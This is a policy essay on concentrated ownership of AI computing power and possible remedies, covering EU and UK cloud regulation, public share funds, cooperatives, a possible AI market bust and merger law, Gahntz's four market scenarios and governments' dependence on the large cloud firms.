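Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers may not use their business customers' private data to compete with them, and must let customers take their data elsewhere. But the act's general duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. The act therefore does not require Amazon to rent scarce chips to every developer on the terms it gives Anthropic. The Commission is investigating whether the act's duties suit cloud services. The investigation was expected to last about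 18 months from November 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*. The Open Markets Institute wants the EU to amend the duties.

From January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, bans fees for switching cloud providers. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that moving the application is still the hard part. The fees matter little to an AI developer. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 60 terabytes, and moving them at 8 cents a gigabyte, a typical list price, costs about $5,000. Rewriting software for another company's chips costs far more.

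Britain has relied more on persuasion. A CMA inquiry concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. Each had 30% to 40% of the British market and Google had 5% to 10%, according to ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary promises from the two companies on switching fees and on making their services work with competitors'. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* suggests that the regulator may be underusing its powers.

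The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, which Microsoft licenses on worse terms to customers who run it on a rival cloud. In October it proposed to designate that software, and a final decision is due in early 2027. At the same time, the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more for cloud customers. In November the CMA began collecting evidence on technical obstacles to using several clouds.

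The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the CMA's restraint and said broader rules would have "impeded investment and innovation" (CCIA, 2026). Owners might build less if they had to share capacity with competitors. Sharing would also be difficult when chips are scarce. If customers want 150,000 chips and an owner has 100,000, the owner can fill two-thirds of each order, which may leave nobody with a large enough cluster, or sell to the highest bidders, which favours the richest. Equal terms would help an ordinary business more than a new frontier developer. The United States has no comparable duty for cloud companies.

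### Taxes, public shares and personal allotments

In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. The public's stake would grow slowly:

public share after n years = 1 − 0.975^n

That gives 22% after ten years. If the companies were worth $10 trillion, the first payment would be $250 billion, or about $930 per adult. Congress has not enacted such a fund, but the government has made deals with individual companies. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and later claimed a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

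A government that owns shares in AI companies gains a reason to protect their profits, including from competition. The fund would also pay only Americans, though much of the revenue comes from customers abroad. A tax on market value would take less when share prices fell, but companies would owe it even in years when they made a loss.

Altman suggested a different method in 2024, which he called universal basic compute. Everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. No large country guarantees its citizens such a share. Estonia has given some of its pupils AI accounts since 2025, but it provides them under a contract with a supplier, not as a right to computing power.

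Allotments would currently be small. A twentieth of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025, shared equally and rented out all year at $2 per chip-hour, would be worth about $37 to each American. If people could sell their allotments, most would probably do so, and the chips would go to the highest bidders. If they could not, much of the capacity would sit idle. The recipients would still depend on the companies running the machines, and a government would be paying a company like Altman's for its services.

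### Cooperatives and non-profits

In *Two popes, two industrial revolutions*, Nathan Schneider (2026), a media scholar who works on cooperative technology, describes organisations whose users own part of an AI service. He traces the idea to *Rerum Novarum*, which inspired Catholics to support cooperatives, including the priest who founded Spain's Mondragon network. He cites Transkribus, which European research institutions jointly own and which transcribes historical documents, and Land O'Lakes, an American farmers' cooperative that gives its members advice based on data they own together. In Switzerland, some developers of the public model Apertus have set up a cooperative whose users own their interface to the model.

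Such organisations need no new law, although Schneider thinks governments could encourage or require suitable forms of ownership for high-risk industries such as AI. Their weakness is a lack of capital. The developers of Apertus used a public supercomputer to train its larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the rough formula, that took about 6 × 10^24 operations, or one-sixteenth of 10^26. The agricultural cooperative Land O'Lakes has worked with Microsoft on farm technology since 2020, so a cooperative can own its data and still rent its computing power from a hyperscaler.

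The need for capital can also change a non-profit. OpenAI began as one in 2015. Four years later it created a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. It removed the cap in October 2025, when the non-profit received about 26% of the shares. Neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's gives customers a vote. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company belonging to the founders would control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

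### Wheeler's warning and the fall in AI shares

A financial crash could undo many of these efforts. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Ahamed, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could pay for much of their AI investment from profits, while investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money from share sales or Middle Eastern sovereign funds. If that funding stopped, the developers would still owe rent on their chips, and the companies renting out those chips would be among the few able to buy the developers.

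Merger law is also weaker in a crash. American courts may allow an otherwise unlawful takeover if the target is about to fail, could not recover through bankruptcy and has no less harmful buyer. A struggling frontier developer might well meet all three conditions.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua. In *Everyone’s Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, Hernandez (2026) compares the sell-off to when Apple's iPhone displaced the BlackBerry, and expects the largest technology companies to absorb AI in a similar way.

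This is not yet the test Wheeler has in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic were still independent in early December, and a 12% fall in an index is far less severe than the railway bankruptcies of the 1870s. Lower share prices also make takeovers harder for a buyer that pays in its own shares.

Wheeler's doubts about regulators have more support. He argued in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* that "scale won" after the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which was meant to open the telephone business to competition, and that AT&T largely reassembled itself after its break-up. Merger enforcement looks weak now too. *Paving the way for job losses* (MacFarlane, 2026) describes a report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee that counted 30 mergers worth over $10 billion in 2025, more than in any of the three previous years. The Democrats accuse the Justice Department of "minimal review". They are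 political opponents of the administration, and the number of deals also depends on interest rates and share prices.

Wheeler's figures can be too high. In December 2025 he said three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that five companies control 71%, so any three of them probably control noticeably less than two-thirds.

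A bailout could keep the present owners in place, even without a merger. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway". Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges governments to prepare to refuse one. A government that lent money could demand something in return, such as fair access for smaller customers.

### Gahntz's four markets

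Conditions on public money are one of the measures that Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, recommends whatever happens to the industry. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, asks how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The answers give four scenarios, to which the remedies above can be matched:

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides compute and chip suppliers | Best-suited remedies |
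|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications | Easy switching between clouds, cooperatives |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Some application makers | Merger control, equal terms, taxes on profits |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Firms with valuable data in one field | Cooperatives that own data, review of exclusive data deals |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers and large technology firms | Separation, limits on stakes, public shares |

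Separation would achieve little in the Generic AI scenario, because a developer refused by one cloud could train or rent a similar model elsewhere. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but few companies can afford to produce them. Profits then go to the owners of the infrastructure, so terms of access matter most. Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the high valuations of frontier laboratories.

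The market in late 2026 lies somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, but most companies cannot afford a frontier training run. This uncertainty favours remedies that governments can easily repeal if they prove unnecessary, such as a rule on switching, over breaking up a company, which is hard to undo.

Gahntz also concludes that compute and chip providers win in every scenario. That may be too confident, because chip owners could lose money, as the railway investors did, if supply exceeded demand.

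### The case for leaving the firms alone

Lawyers and industry groups argue that the cloud companies already compete. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* points out that no single supplier has a monopoly and that Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also sell cloud services. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft alone for computing power and now rents it from several companies. Customers pay much less for a given capability than they did a year or two ago.

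Lower prices for older capabilities don't help a company that needs the newest ones. Anthropic pays SpaceX about four times the ordinary rental price, which suggests that competition among compute owners is weak for large orders at short notice. That competition could strengthen as supply grows, so its current weakness is a better argument for temporary rules than for permanent separation.

Crane (2024) argues in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* that AI will erode the assumptions behind competition law, because companies could learn what customers want without relying on market prices, and because software that can expand almost without limit favours a few giant firms. He expects regulation to replace much of antitrust, perhaps with officials telling companies what goals their AI systems must pursue. Regulators would then have to understand and check those goals, which is difficult even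 for the developers.

Breaking up the firms might also slow safety work. A developer with less money could cut the staff who test its models, and more competitors would have to agree before anyone could safely slow down. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, instead suspects that the American giants talk about risk because they want to stop competing with each other and gain protection from China. Both concerns can be legitimate. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, so it could permit a shared safety test while still forbidding them to fix prices or divide customers.

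Some Americans fear that restrictions would help China. Smaller American companies might be unable to pay for the largest clusters, and a forced sale could interrupt research for years. But China's progress has come from several competing developers with far less compute. The United States broke up AT&T in 1984, when many feared that Japan was overtaking the country in electronics, and the American technology industry led the world in the following decade.

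### Governments that depend on the firms

Governments may be reluctant to weaken companies they rely on for defence. Since 2022 the US military has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a contract worth up to $9 billion. The officials who would lose a reliable supplier if one of these firms were broken up have more influence over national security policy than a start-up that cannot rent chips.

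Governments can act harshly towards AI companies they depend on. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. The US government was trying to remove a limit on its own power. Proposals that give officials more control over AI companies, such as public shares with voting rights, could therefore increase the risk that a small group misuses AI to hold on to power.

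Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reports complaints from some smaller British cloud providers that the largest have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, and that public contracts do not always go out to fair tender. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, because it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. This does not prove that the alleged access or Gurr's appointment affected the cloud decision of March 2026, which also offered faster results than a formal investigation.

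The EU can restrain Amazon and Microsoft more easily because they are foreign, but its members still need American chips, and the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against European digital rules. Governments can also use public contracts, which is less confrontational. A ministry that divides its work among several cloud providers gains bargaining power and gives smaller providers some revenue, but it has to pay for software that runs on all their systems.
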